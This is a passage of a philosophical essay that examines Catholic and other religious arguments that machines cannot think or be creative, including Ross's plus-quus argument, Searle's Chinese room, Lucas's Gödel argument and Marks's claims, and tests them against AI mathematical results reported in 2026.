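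The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters avoids this by giving up more. In a passage that Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote, he says that we bear the image because God has promised us an everlasting relationship with him, not because of any superior quality such as reason, freedom or even love. Peters accepts that we therefore cannot rely on any innate quality to distinguish us from "artificially constructed creatures". This seems to be a real clarification, because he can no longer offer human abilities as evidence that human beings are special, and he cannot rule out that God might make the same promise to a machine. It would be evasive to appeal to God's promise when a machine does well and return to citing human brilliance when it does badly.

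### Why insist that machines do not think?

In paragraphs 50 to 53 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo sets out the Catholic Church's official teaching that human dignity does not depend on what a person can do. The Vatican had already said in *Antiqua et Nova* that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages us to value people for the work they can perform, when their worth comes from being created in God's image.

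Yet both documents also insist that machines lack something humans have. *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI can think, and Leo writes, in a passage that Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote, that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". If a person who cannot reason has full dignity, it is puzzling that the Church cares so much whether a computer can reason.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* opens by calling intelligence "an essential aspect" of how God created us in his image. If human worth rests on that image, then it seems to depend on intelligence.

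The Catholic reply is that reason is part of human nature but does not determine a person's worth. Having four legs is part of a dog's nature, but a dog that has lost a leg is still fully a dog. In the same way, a newborn baby is a rational kind of creature before it can reason, and a woman with dementia remains one after she has lost that ability. A brilliant mathematician reasons better than either of them but has the same dignity. On this view, intelligence can be essential to the image of God without each person having to demonstrate it.

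Bjork (2008), a computer scientist, sees no conflict between human-level AI and biblical teaching on the soul. He argues, as quoted by Matalon, that rationality may be necessary for being in God's image without being sufficient. Similarly, a judge has to know the law, but a person can know the law without being a judge. So a machine could be fully rational and still not bear God's image, and its existence would take nothing away from the people who do.

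Given these two replies, the Church could accept that machines think without any loss to human dignity. Its denial must therefore have some other basis. The simplest possibility is that the Church believes the denial is true, because machines understand nothing according to its long-standing account of understanding. That account is a commitment about minds, separate from the doctrine of human worth, and should be judged on its own arguments.

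*Antiqua et Nova* also gives a practical reason not to call machines intelligent. If we call a machine intelligent because of its output, we may start to judge each other by output, and the old and the disabled would then be judged poorly. Dorobantu has a related worry, that we stop valuing things once we understand how they work and may one day do this to people. The document's fear is sensible, but it isn't evidence about whether machines think. It also fits poorly with the Church's own teaching that the mistake is to rank people by their intelligence, which would be just as wrong if computers had never been built.

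The denial may matter more for the machine's status than for ours. If any being with a rational nature has dignity, even one that cannot use its reason, then a machine that really understood things might have a claim to dignity too, and we would have to ask whether we could go on owning it and switching it off. Bjork's distinction offers a way to avoid this conclusion, since a rational machine might still not be in God's image. But then the Church would have to say that humans have dignity and a thinking machine has none because God chose humans, and it would need some way of knowing that he had not chosen the machine.

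## The argument that only an immaterial mind can reason

The Catholic Church's account of understanding comes mainly from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who took much of it from Aristotle. His followers, the Thomists, hold that to understand something is to grasp what all things of one kind have in common, which they call a universal, and that nothing purely material can do this. If they are right, no computer understands anything. Their objection starts from what thinking is, and someone could accept it without believing in God, whereas the objection that Turing answered depended on which creatures God had chosen to give souls to.

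### Five million trees

A circle on a blackboard is made of chalk and has a certain size. The circle you picture in your head has some size too. But the concept of a circle that you use in geometry covers every possible circle. Thomists say the intellect forms this concept by abstraction, leaving out the chalk and the size and keeping what makes the thing a circle.

The American Catholic philosopher Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, borrows an example from an older Thomist textbook to show that concepts are not mental pictures. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but they can't picture fifty trees distinctly from forty-nine. Yet they understand the difference between 5,000,000 trees and 4,999,999. A picture in the brain wouldn't be a concept either. If the neurons that fired when you thought about circles formed a ring, that ring would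 be just one more circle, of a particular size and probably a bit lopsided.

Aquinas inferred that an intellect that knows universals must itself be immaterial. This seems to confuse a thought with its subject, since a thought about a red car isn't red. The philosopher Robert Pasnau has accused Aquinas of this mistake, which he calls the "content fallacy". Feser answers that a thought about circles does share the relevant property with the universal, because it too applies to every circle without exception, and nothing material could do that. This makes the argument valid, but a materialist will deny that nothing material could do that, since the printed word "circle" consists of ink and applies to every circle. A Thomist will reply that the ink does so only because people understand it that way, which is true, but the Thomist still has to prove that the same holds for brains.

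Thomists hold that the immaterial intellect belongs to the rational soul. They think of the soul as what makes a human body alive and able to understand and choose, not as a separate being that operates the body. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* stresses that spirit and matter form "a single nature" in us. Aquinas also thought that people cannot normally understand anything without mental images, which he regarded as bodily. He observed that an injury to the organ of imagination can stop people from understanding things they used to know. Because he held that bodily processes are necessary but not sufficient for human thought, his view is consistent with the fact that thought depends on the brain and that dementia impairs it.

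Aquinas held that this one intelligence works in two modes. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth. A student following a proof uses both, because she moves from line to line and also has to see that each line follows. If she needed a further proof of that, she would need a proof of the further proof too, and she would never finish. On this account, steps that nobody grasps are not reasoning, so a machine that only carried out the steps would not count as even half intelligent.

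### What the Vatican does with this

The Vatican relies on this account in *Antiqua et Nova* when it says that AI performs tasks but does not think. It faults the Turing test for checking only particular intellectual tasks and leaving out much of what minds do, including abstraction. It says that current AI works with quantitative data and computational logic, and remains "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework". It adds that AI has no body, and that its training is unlike the way a child grows up among sensations, feelings and other people. Pope Leo makes the same denial more briefly in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he says that AI systems do not understand what they produce.

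The Vatican conflates the objection that a machine has no immaterial intellect with the objection that it has no body or life history. Thomists connect the two because they think we abstract our concepts from what we sense. But engineers could give a machine a body. A robot that spent twenty years moving around a home and living with a family would partly answer the second objection, but it would be no closer to having an immaterial intellect.

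The document also gives very little argument that the intellect is immaterial. It says that the human person transcends the material world through the soul, without elaborating. That is reasonable in a text meant largely for parents, teachers and bishops, but a sceptic has to look elsewhere for the reasons.

The phrase about a logical-mathematical framework also suggests that machines are good at logic and mathematics but that thinking is beyond them. On the best modern defence of the Thomist position, however, a machine cannot even add.

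### Plus and quus

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that some of our thinking is exact in a way that no physical process could be. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, sets the argument out in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and drawing logical inferences. A piece of thinking is determinate if there is a fact about exactly which operation the thinker is performing, as opposed to any incompatible one. "Determinate" in this sense has nothing to do with whether causes fix their effects.

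To show that physical processes are not determinate, Ross borrows an example that the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", or quaddition, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose the owner of a calculator has only ever typed in numbers below 57, and is now about to enter 68 and 57.

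| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything the calculator has done so far fits both columns, which differ only in the last row. If the owner presses the keys and sees 125, she has ruled out quus, but not an operation that matches addition up to some larger number, such as Feser's 3,998,702, and gives 5 from there on. However far she tests, the two operations could diverge at a larger number, just as many curves pass through any finite set of points. Ross puts the point of divergence beyond the conjectured life of the universe. He adds that even an infinite record might not be enough, since two operations could agree on all the even numbers and differ on some of the odd ones.

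One reply is that an engineer can rule out quus by opening the calculator, since a machine that quadded would need a part that checked whether either number had reached 57, and there isn't one. But this doesn't rule out operations that differ from addition only where the sum is beyond the machine's capacity. A typical eight-digit calculator shows an error if you add 1 to 99,999,999. We would say that it adds but has run out of digits, though someone else could say that it correctly performs an operation whose result at that point is "error". Kripke argues, and Feser agrees, that what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is meant to be running. We can ask the designer which program that is, but we can't find out from the circuits alone.

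Kripke's imaginary sceptic concluded that there is no fact about which operation is being performed. Ross concluded instead that the machine only simulates addition, that it "adds the way puppets walk," because real adding would exclude every incompatible operation and the machine's process excludes none of them.

### Whether people add

Kripke had aimed his example at people. You too have done only finitely many sums. If you insist that you have always meant plus, the sceptic asks how you know that you didn't mean quus by "plus". Remembering what went through your head doesn't settle the question, because words and mental pictures can be interpreted in more than one way, just as marks on paper can. If the sceptic is right, human thinking is no more determinate than what the calculator does.

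Ross thinks nobody can seriously believe that human thought is never determinate. Consider the inference "If it is Monday, the museum is shut; it is Monday; so the museum is shut." It is valid because any inference of that form with true premises has a true conclusion, whatever its subject. If nothing settled whether you were using that form or a defective one that happens to agree with it in the cases you have met, nothing would settle whether you had reasoned validly. The same would be true of the sceptic's reasoning. Anyone who says that we only simulate addition must also know exactly what addition is in order to say what we are failing to do, and knowing that would already be a determinate thought.

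One reply is that using "plus" correctly means fitting in with other people. Peter Dillard, Ross's main critic, takes a version of this from W. V. Quine, in which you count as adding as long as your answers don't make others stare or roll their eyes. Feser answers this easily. Beginners in logic find it bizarre to infer that the sky is blue from "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue" and "It is not true that 2 + 2 = 5", yet the inference is valid. Many of them will nod at "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining", which is invalid, since someone may have been hosing the pavement. Stares and nods also need interpreting, so they can't fix the meaning of everything else.

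So Ross seems to be right that we really do add, but it is less clear what adding requires. Nobody can add two trillion-digit numbers, but Ross treats that limit as accidental, like his own inability to reason in Portuguese. He doesn't treat a calculator's eight-digit limit the same way. This isn't unfair in itself, because if we do add, something must make our limits accidental. But the self-defeat argument doesn't show what that something is, or that it couldn't be physical.

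Feser proposes a kind of mental act that cannot be separated from its meaning. A word could have meant something else, but the thought of addition could not have been about anything else, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. Kripke had considered a similar idea and called it "desperate", because it leaves the nature of such a state completely mysterious. Feser replies that a mystery is better than an incoherence. He also points out that long before Kripke, Scholastic philosophers, the heirs of the medieval schools, distinguished signs such as smoke, which is a sign of fire but also a thing in its own right, from concepts, which are only signs.

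That history shows that Feser did not make up the idea to rescue Ross's argument, and that he is drawing on a prior commitment about minds rather than AI. But the proposal does little more than name what we wanted explained. A materialist could say, with about as much justification, that some brain states have exact meanings in a way nobody has yet worked out.

### Dillard's cells

Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, argues that the quus example shows only that we can't tell from a physical record which operation something is performing. It doesn't follow, as Ross may have assumed, that there is no fact about which operation it is.

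Feser replied that Ross and Kripke both say explicitly that their point is about what is the case, not what we can know. Kripke held that even an omniscient God who knew all your past behaviour and sensations would find nothing in them that made it true that you meant plus rather than quus. Feser compared this to a geometry teacher's remark that no perfect circle exists in the material world, which doesn't mean only that we haven't found one.

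Dillard returned to the argument in 2014 with an example from biology, which Feser quotes. When a cell undergoes mitosis, it produces nuclei with exact copies of its chromosomes. Dillard invents "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for some enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division any cell has ever undergone fits both descriptions. Yet cells really do undergo mitosis, and nobody concludes that there is something immaterial about them.

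Feser accepts all of this except the parallel. He thinks Ross's argument is about things with meaning, such as thoughts, and that cell division has none. But this doesn't quite fit what Ross wrote. Ross complained that Kripke started from what people mean when he should have started from what they are doing, and he applied his own conclusion to every physical process, including a falling stone. If a cell can be doing one definite thing despite its finite record, then a brain's finite record doesn't show that the brain isn't doing one definite thing.

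Ross would probably say that mitosis is a definite natural structure, like a benzene ring, but not a "pure function" like addition. The description of a benzene ring includes the kind of atoms involved, whereas addition is the same whatever does the adding. He also says that the finite record only illustrates the indeterminacy. He thinks the indeterminacy exists because no physical thing has a feature that settles what the result would be in every case, including those that never arise.

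That is a stronger argument, but material things do seem to have features that concern what they would do in cases that never arise. An unstruck match would still have lit if someone had struck it. Dillard also raised this point, and Feser replied that a material thing's powers only approximate an exact rule. A damp match won't light, and a calculator that tends to give correct sums also tends to jam. We need a standard of success to count the sums as the calculator's function and the jams as breakdowns. Dillard hasn't found one in the physical facts, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

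### Function and history

The obvious source of a standard is a thing's function. Dillard argued that computer circuits have definite functions because an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, really differs from an OR gate, whose output is 1 when either input is. This is a bad example for him, because the same circuit can be either gate. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if engineers let high voltage stand for 1, and an OR gate if they let it stand for 0. Nothing physical in the circuit determines which convention applies. Feser argues more generally that an artefact gets its function from its makers and users.

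The makers of today's AI systems repeatedly adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs improved, rather than writing out the operations the systems perform. One could argue that this history gives a system functions of its own, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. A system that survived the adjustments because it got sums right would then have the function of adding, and a wrong answer would be a failure by its own standard. A Thomist would presumably reply that training is another way for makers to impose a purpose from outside.

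It is harder for a Thomist to give that reply about the brain, because Aristotelians believe that living things have purposes by nature. If a heart can malfunction by a natural standard, perhaps a brain can too, and then the sceptic's question about malfunctions has a physical answer in our case. Feser doubts that natural purposes are exact enough, and borrows an example from Hilary Putnam. Dogs have evolved some internal state that helps them get meat. But a dog would be just as happy and well fed with vegetable protein that tastes exactly like meat, so nothing in its evolution settles whether the state stands for meat or for anything with that smell and taste. Likewise, meaning "plus" never gave anyone an evolutionary advantage over meaning an operation that differs from it only at numbers too big to write down.

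Other philosophers think that a brain state gets its meaning from its causes, so that a state means *triangle* if triangles typically cause it. Feser, following John Haldane, objects that causes can't distinguish the thought of a triangle from the thought of a closed three-sided figure with straight edges, because every triangle is such a figure and every such figure is a triangle. Yet having three angles and having three sides are different properties, and it takes some geometry to show that they always go together. A materialist could answer that one thought includes the idea of an angle and the other the idea of a side, and that angles and sides affect us differently. Brian Leftow has tentatively suggested considering the brain's surroundings as well. Feser replies that even if we treat the brain and the rest of the universe as one big machine, we can still ask whether its next output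 is a malfunction.

None of these theories has won general agreement, as Ross's defenders can fairly point out. But the claim that no physical process is determinate would also rule out theories nobody has thought of yet. The examples of calculators and dogs make it plausible, but not certain, that meaning is hard to find in matter, which is a serious weakness in an argument meant to prove the intellect immaterial.

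### The man in the Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion about computers in 1980 without appealing to an immaterial intellect. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but he has no idea what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it has syntax, the rules for handling symbols, but not semantics, their meaning.

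Ross tells a similar, shorter story in a footnote. A device is asked for a sum, goes to an address, collects the answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. It could give all the same answers as an adding machine without doing any adding.

The most popular reply to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, not to the man alone. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics say that one head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that one set would include an understanding of Chinese that the man couldn't report through the other. People's intuitions about this differ, and probably will continue to.

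Searle and Ross disagree about brains. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, as stomachs produce digestion, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers could understand too. He denied only that running a program is enough. But neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to the meanings of words, so his objection to computers might seem to apply to brains as well. Searle answered that brains obviously produce understanding somehow. A Thomist can instead accept that the objection applies to brains and conclude that the intellect is not a brain. This is more consistent than Searle's position, but it requires an immaterial power, which his does not.

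### A more convincing simulation

In an article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues claimed that AI already has human-level intelligence, by which they meant that it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that this definition is too loose because it counts mimicry as intelligence, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" would count fool's gold as gold. He thinks that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. In his view, computers only simulate these abilities because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks may get better every year without becoming magic, and says that more data and better algorithms yield only "a more convincing simulation".

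Feser calls this a straightforward conceptual point, not a hypothesis about the evidence, but it is straightforward only to someone who already accepts that physical processes can't amount to understanding. Otherwise the comparison with conjurors applies equally well to neurons. He also treats the evidence unevenly. He thinks a program's mistake about a word's meaning reveals that it doesn't understand, but he gives no weight to later versions getting it right. Such mistakes shouldn't be much evidence against understanding if he doesn't count success as evidence for it.

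Dillard's remaining objection was that if thoughts are immaterial and we observe only bodies, Ross leaves us unable to know what anyone else is thinking. Feser answers that every theory of the mind has this problem, which is roughly true. We assume that other people understand addition because they are the same kind of creature as us. We can't do that with machines, and Ross has told us to ignore their outputs, so we have only the theory to go on. Accordingly, in *Does AI Have a Soul?* (2025), a lecture from a Thomist standpoint, Edmund Lazzari argues from how AI systems work that they lack genuine abstraction. Thomists have often treated sentences that apply a general term to a particular thing, such as "This cat is black", as the outward sign of an immaterial intellect. Chatbots now routinely produce such sentences, so Thomists need a reason like Lazzari's for not attributing an immaterial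 intellect to them.

Even if thought is immaterial, a machine might still be able to think. Ross concludes that adding is not a wholly physical process, which is compatible with God giving a machine an immaterial intellect, as Turing imagined. To rule that out, Thomists add that a rational soul is the form of a living body. A computer is an assembly of parts whose purpose comes from outside, and on their principles anything with a rational soul would be a living creature, even if it looked like a computer. So the claim that a computer can never think depends partly on Aristotle's theory of living things and artefacts, which Ross's argument about addition doesn't establish.

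The argument also sets no limit on what machines can do. Ross says that a machine gets the results we get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", and he compares it to a flight simulator, which gives pilots real training without leaving the ground. The comparison understates what machines can do, because a simulated calculation gives the same usable answer as a real one, while a simulated flight doesn't take anyone anywhere. A proof is valid whether or not whatever produced it understood it, so Ross could accept that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that it had reasoned. To limit machines' performance, his argument would need the further premise that some tasks can't be done well without understanding. Ross names no such task, and his favourite example is arithmetic, which machines have done better than us for decades.

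## Predictions of what machines could never do

Ross accepted that a machine might get every sum right and denied only that it was adding. Other defenders of human uniqueness have been bolder, naming things that people can do and machines never will. J. R. Lucas named one in 1961, relying on a theorem of logic. Several popular books published since 2018 name others, including creativity and common sense. Such predictions are more useful than Ross's argument for anticipating what machines will do, but they can turn out to be wrong.

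### Lucas and the unprovable sentence

Lucas was an Oxford philosopher and an Anglican, but his argument does not depend on belief in God. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove "that minds cannot be explained as machines". The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had published the theorem in 1931. It is about formal systems, which are lists of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Spelled out, Lucas's argument runs:

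1. A computer follows fixed rules, so it can prove only what some formal system can prove.
2. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which means in effect "This sentence has no proof in this system." (Officially G is about whole numbers, because Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers.)
3. The system cannot prove G. If it could, it could also check the proof by arithmetic and so prove that G has a proof. That is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent.
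4. So G has no proof in the system, which is exactly what G means. G is therefore true, and we can see that it is.
5. So for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth that we can see and it cannot prove.
6. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version of Lucas's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with all our cognitive abilities, even in principle. Lucas's claim is about performance, because the Gödel sentence G is a specific sentence that the machine fails to prove.

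Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950, as the third of nine objections he considered. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but said that people had only asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one, and that someone who finds a question a machine can't answer has outdone only that machine, since a different one could prove the statement the first could not. In a 1947 talk he had also said that a machine expected to be infallible could not be intelligent. Gödel's limit applies to systems that never contradict themselves, and a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects itself, as mathematicians do, need not be one of them.

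Lucas had a fair answer to part of this. For any machine that someone claimed was equal to his mind, he needed to find only one truth that it could not prove, so he didn't have to beat every machine at once.

But the fourth step is still a problem. We can see that G is true only if we know that the system is consistent. The machine can prove, as we can, that *if* the system is consistent then G is true. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. We may be confident that a small textbook system is consistent, but we would not be confident about one complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do. Even experts get this wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were plainly true,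 and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

Suppose Lucas's own mind is a machine. It has its own G, and to see that this G is true he would have to establish that his mind is consistent, which he can't do any more than the machine can. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we give up when we notice them, while an inconsistent machine would go on to prove anything at all. He is right about people, but a machine could also give up contradictions when it found them. And correcting our mistakes doesn't show that our beliefs would be consistent once we had finished.

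The philosopher C. H. Whiteley borrowed Lucas's title for a reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), in which he compared the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He said he was not defending the view that minds are machines. His best-known example is a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently say that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that they have a superior kind of mind.

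Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve. He believed the first, but he didn't think his theorem proved it.

Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would do little to limit superintelligence. A machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence might still prove every theorem ever published. Lucas also allowed that we might build something with a mind of its own out of electronic parts, though he would no longer have called it a machine. He could therefore have accepted that engineers had built a superintelligence able to do everything a mathematician does, without giving up his claim about machines.

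### Marks and the lemon

Robert J. Marks argues that computers can only follow algorithms, meaning step-by-step instructions, and that much of what makes us human is not algorithmic. He makes this argument in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable* (Marks 2022), an extract from the first chapter of his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*. Marks is a computer engineer at Baylor University, a Baptist university in Texas. He also directs the Walter Bradley Center at the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. The page containing the extract ends with an appeal for donations, so that the Center can keep publishing "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

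Marks's first example is biting into a lemon. You can describe the chemistry to a man born without taste or smell, but you can't give him the experience. Marks says you can't write software that has it either.

There are things that no algorithm can do. *Cannot Compute*, an article in the Christian magazine Salvo, defends the same view and gives the example of finding the smallest size to which a file can be compressed. No algorithm can work this out for every file above a certain size, but people can't either. In mathematics, a task is non-computable when no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case. The taste of a lemon isn't an answer to anything, so a computer that can't taste one has not failed to compute something. The lemon example supports the claim that machines have no experiences, but it leaves open what they can do.

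Marks says AI will never replace lawyers, doctors, military strategists or design engineers. He argues that true intelligence requires creativity, an ear for humour and the ability to disentangle ambiguities, and that anything non-algorithmic is "beyond the reach of AI".

His treatment of mathematics shows what is wrong with this inference. He says that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic because they proceed step by step from axioms. That is true of checking a proof, but not of finding one. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Finding proofs is therefore non-computable in the strict sense. Machines still find them, much as mathematicians do, by trying things that might work. So even when a task is non-computable in general, a computer may still be able to do it in the cases we care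 about.

Creativity is the most important item on Marks's list. A longer extract, *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook* (Marks 2022), says that AI "will never be creative or have understanding", then adds that machines may mimic "certain other human traits". The word "other" suggests that he thought they could not even mimic creativity.

In *Machines with Minds?* (Marks), taken from the second chapter, he also proposed a way to check this, adopting the existing Lovelace test. A program passes if it produces something by a repeatable process, not a hardware fault, and its designer cannot explain how. Selmer Bringsjord, who defended the theological objection against Turing, had devised the test with two colleagues. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s.

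Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It won partly with a move that experts thought no human would have made. He says the program failed the test because it did what its makers had trained it to do, which was play Go. In his view, it would have passed if it had beaten every opponent at Parcheesi, a simple children's game, or had tried to distract Lee with trash talk.

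### Three more books

Jay Richards, a Catholic writer on economics, sets a similar limit in *The Human Advantage* (2018). He expects smart machines to take over routine tasks and leave people the work that calls for creativity, courage and collaboration. He thinks more computing power will not change this, because machines are tools with no minds or purposes of their own. The website for Marks's *Non-Computable You* lists him as an endorser and as director of a centre for life, religion and family at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

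Richards bases his forecast of what machines can do on a premise about what they are. But a company deciding whether to replace a designer will ask whether the software's designs are good, not whether the software has purposes. So he needs a further argument that only something with a mind can do good creative work.

John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist, is more cautious. Much of his book *2084* (2020), expanded in 2024 as *2084 and the AI Revolution*, is about the Bible, and he is open about arguing as a Christian. He describes an AI system as something that does a task for which people need intelligence, without being intelligent itself. He argues that nobody knows how to build consciousness because nobody can explain it. He is sceptical about AGI, but his warnings do not assume that it will never arrive, and he takes seriously the possibility that a tyrant could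 use very powerful AI to control the world.

Erik Larson is a computer scientist whose *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came from Harvard University Press. The Discovery Institute has listed him as a fellow, but the book gives no religious reasons. He starts from a distinction that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a rule. If it rains, the street gets wet, and it is raining, so the street is wet.
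- Induction generalises from cases. The street has been wet after every shower so far, so it probably always will be.
- Abduction guesses at an explanation. The street is wet, so perhaps it rained, or perhaps someone opened a fire hydrant.

Larson argues that early AI relied on deduction and machine learning relies on induction, while ordinary intelligence depends on abduction, because we are always picking the likeliest explanation out of countless possible ones. Nobody has a theory of how we do this, he argues, so nobody can program it. The "myth" of his title is that AGI is inevitable and that we are already on the way to it. He does not say that AGI is impossible, but he does say that with existing knowledge of AI, nobody could engineer the inferences needed to read a newspaper or hold a basic conversation.

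### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among a given number of points that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had roughly estimated how fast this maximum grows with the number of points, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than his estimate allowed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot, and experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

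On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of ordinary computing on each result.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems like dividing a school into two classes to separate as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best division in every case, but a method from the 1990s always separates at least 87 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more, on the standard assumption that some problems have no fast exact solution. The AI's proof has a certificate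 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages she sent him that night. She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information so that errors show up. Researchers in the field had been using two other codes.

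On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone had asked him at dinner the night before whether this was still several years away.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Dozens of problems have fallen in the last few months, either to AI alone or to people who relied heavily on it. In the middle of 2025 the big news had been that AI could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By any ordinary standard, then, machines can now do new mathematics.

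### Is it creative?

Marks responded to the unit distance result within weeks, in Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026). He called it a "jaw-dropping job", but he thought the model had shown only horizontal innovation, by applying tools from one part of mathematics to a problem in another. Horizontal innovation combines existing ideas, like the intermittent windscreen wiper, whose inventor got the idea from blinking. Vertical innovation, a term that came from William Dembski, requires raw creativity. Marks's examples are Newton's calculus, relativity, John von Neumann's game theory and Claude Shannon's theory of information.

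Some observers without a religious argument said much the same. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The October results fit this description less well. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372.

It is harder to say whether the techniques were new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he is stunned by the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems, because both use a trick of his own where he had not expected it. Marks could accept this and still call the solutions horizontal. Moshkovitz's description counts more against Marks's view, because she says the machine made up the central object in the proof.

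A new code is a much smaller achievement than calculus, as Marks might point out, but so is nearly everything human mathematicians have done. If creativity means founding a field, then most mathematics professors aren't creative, and neither was the man who invented the wiper, so creativity in that sense can hardly be what separates people in general from machines.

It is also a much harder test than the one Marks set in 2022, which a program could have passed by winning at Parcheesi. In his article on the unit distance result, he says the most astonishing thing is that the model "was not trained specifically for mathematics". That sounds very much like a program doing something beyond what its makers trained it for. If he replied that general training includes mathematics, no achievement could ever count, because general training includes a little of almost everything people have written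 about.

Bringsjord's stricter wording doesn't help Marks either. Engineers know how they trained these models, but they can't explain in detail how a model arrived at a particular new code. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't explain what it does, just as knowing where a mathematician went to university doesn't explain her theorems. Turing foresaw this gap in understanding in 1950, when he wanted his definition of a machine to include working machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the methods used to build them were largely experimental.

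Marks says he will concede when AI has "the equivalent of a true flash of genius", and in May he saw no sign of one. He borrows the phrase partly from Penrose, and mentions that Nikola Tesla and Carl Friedrich Gauss both described their discoveries as arriving like lightning. Both men were describing how having an idea felt. No mathematical proof could satisfy Marks if he wants AI to have that feeling. If he instead wants a result that only a genius would have reached, he should say whether proving the Riemann hypothesis would be enough.

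### Ambiguity, conversation and explanation

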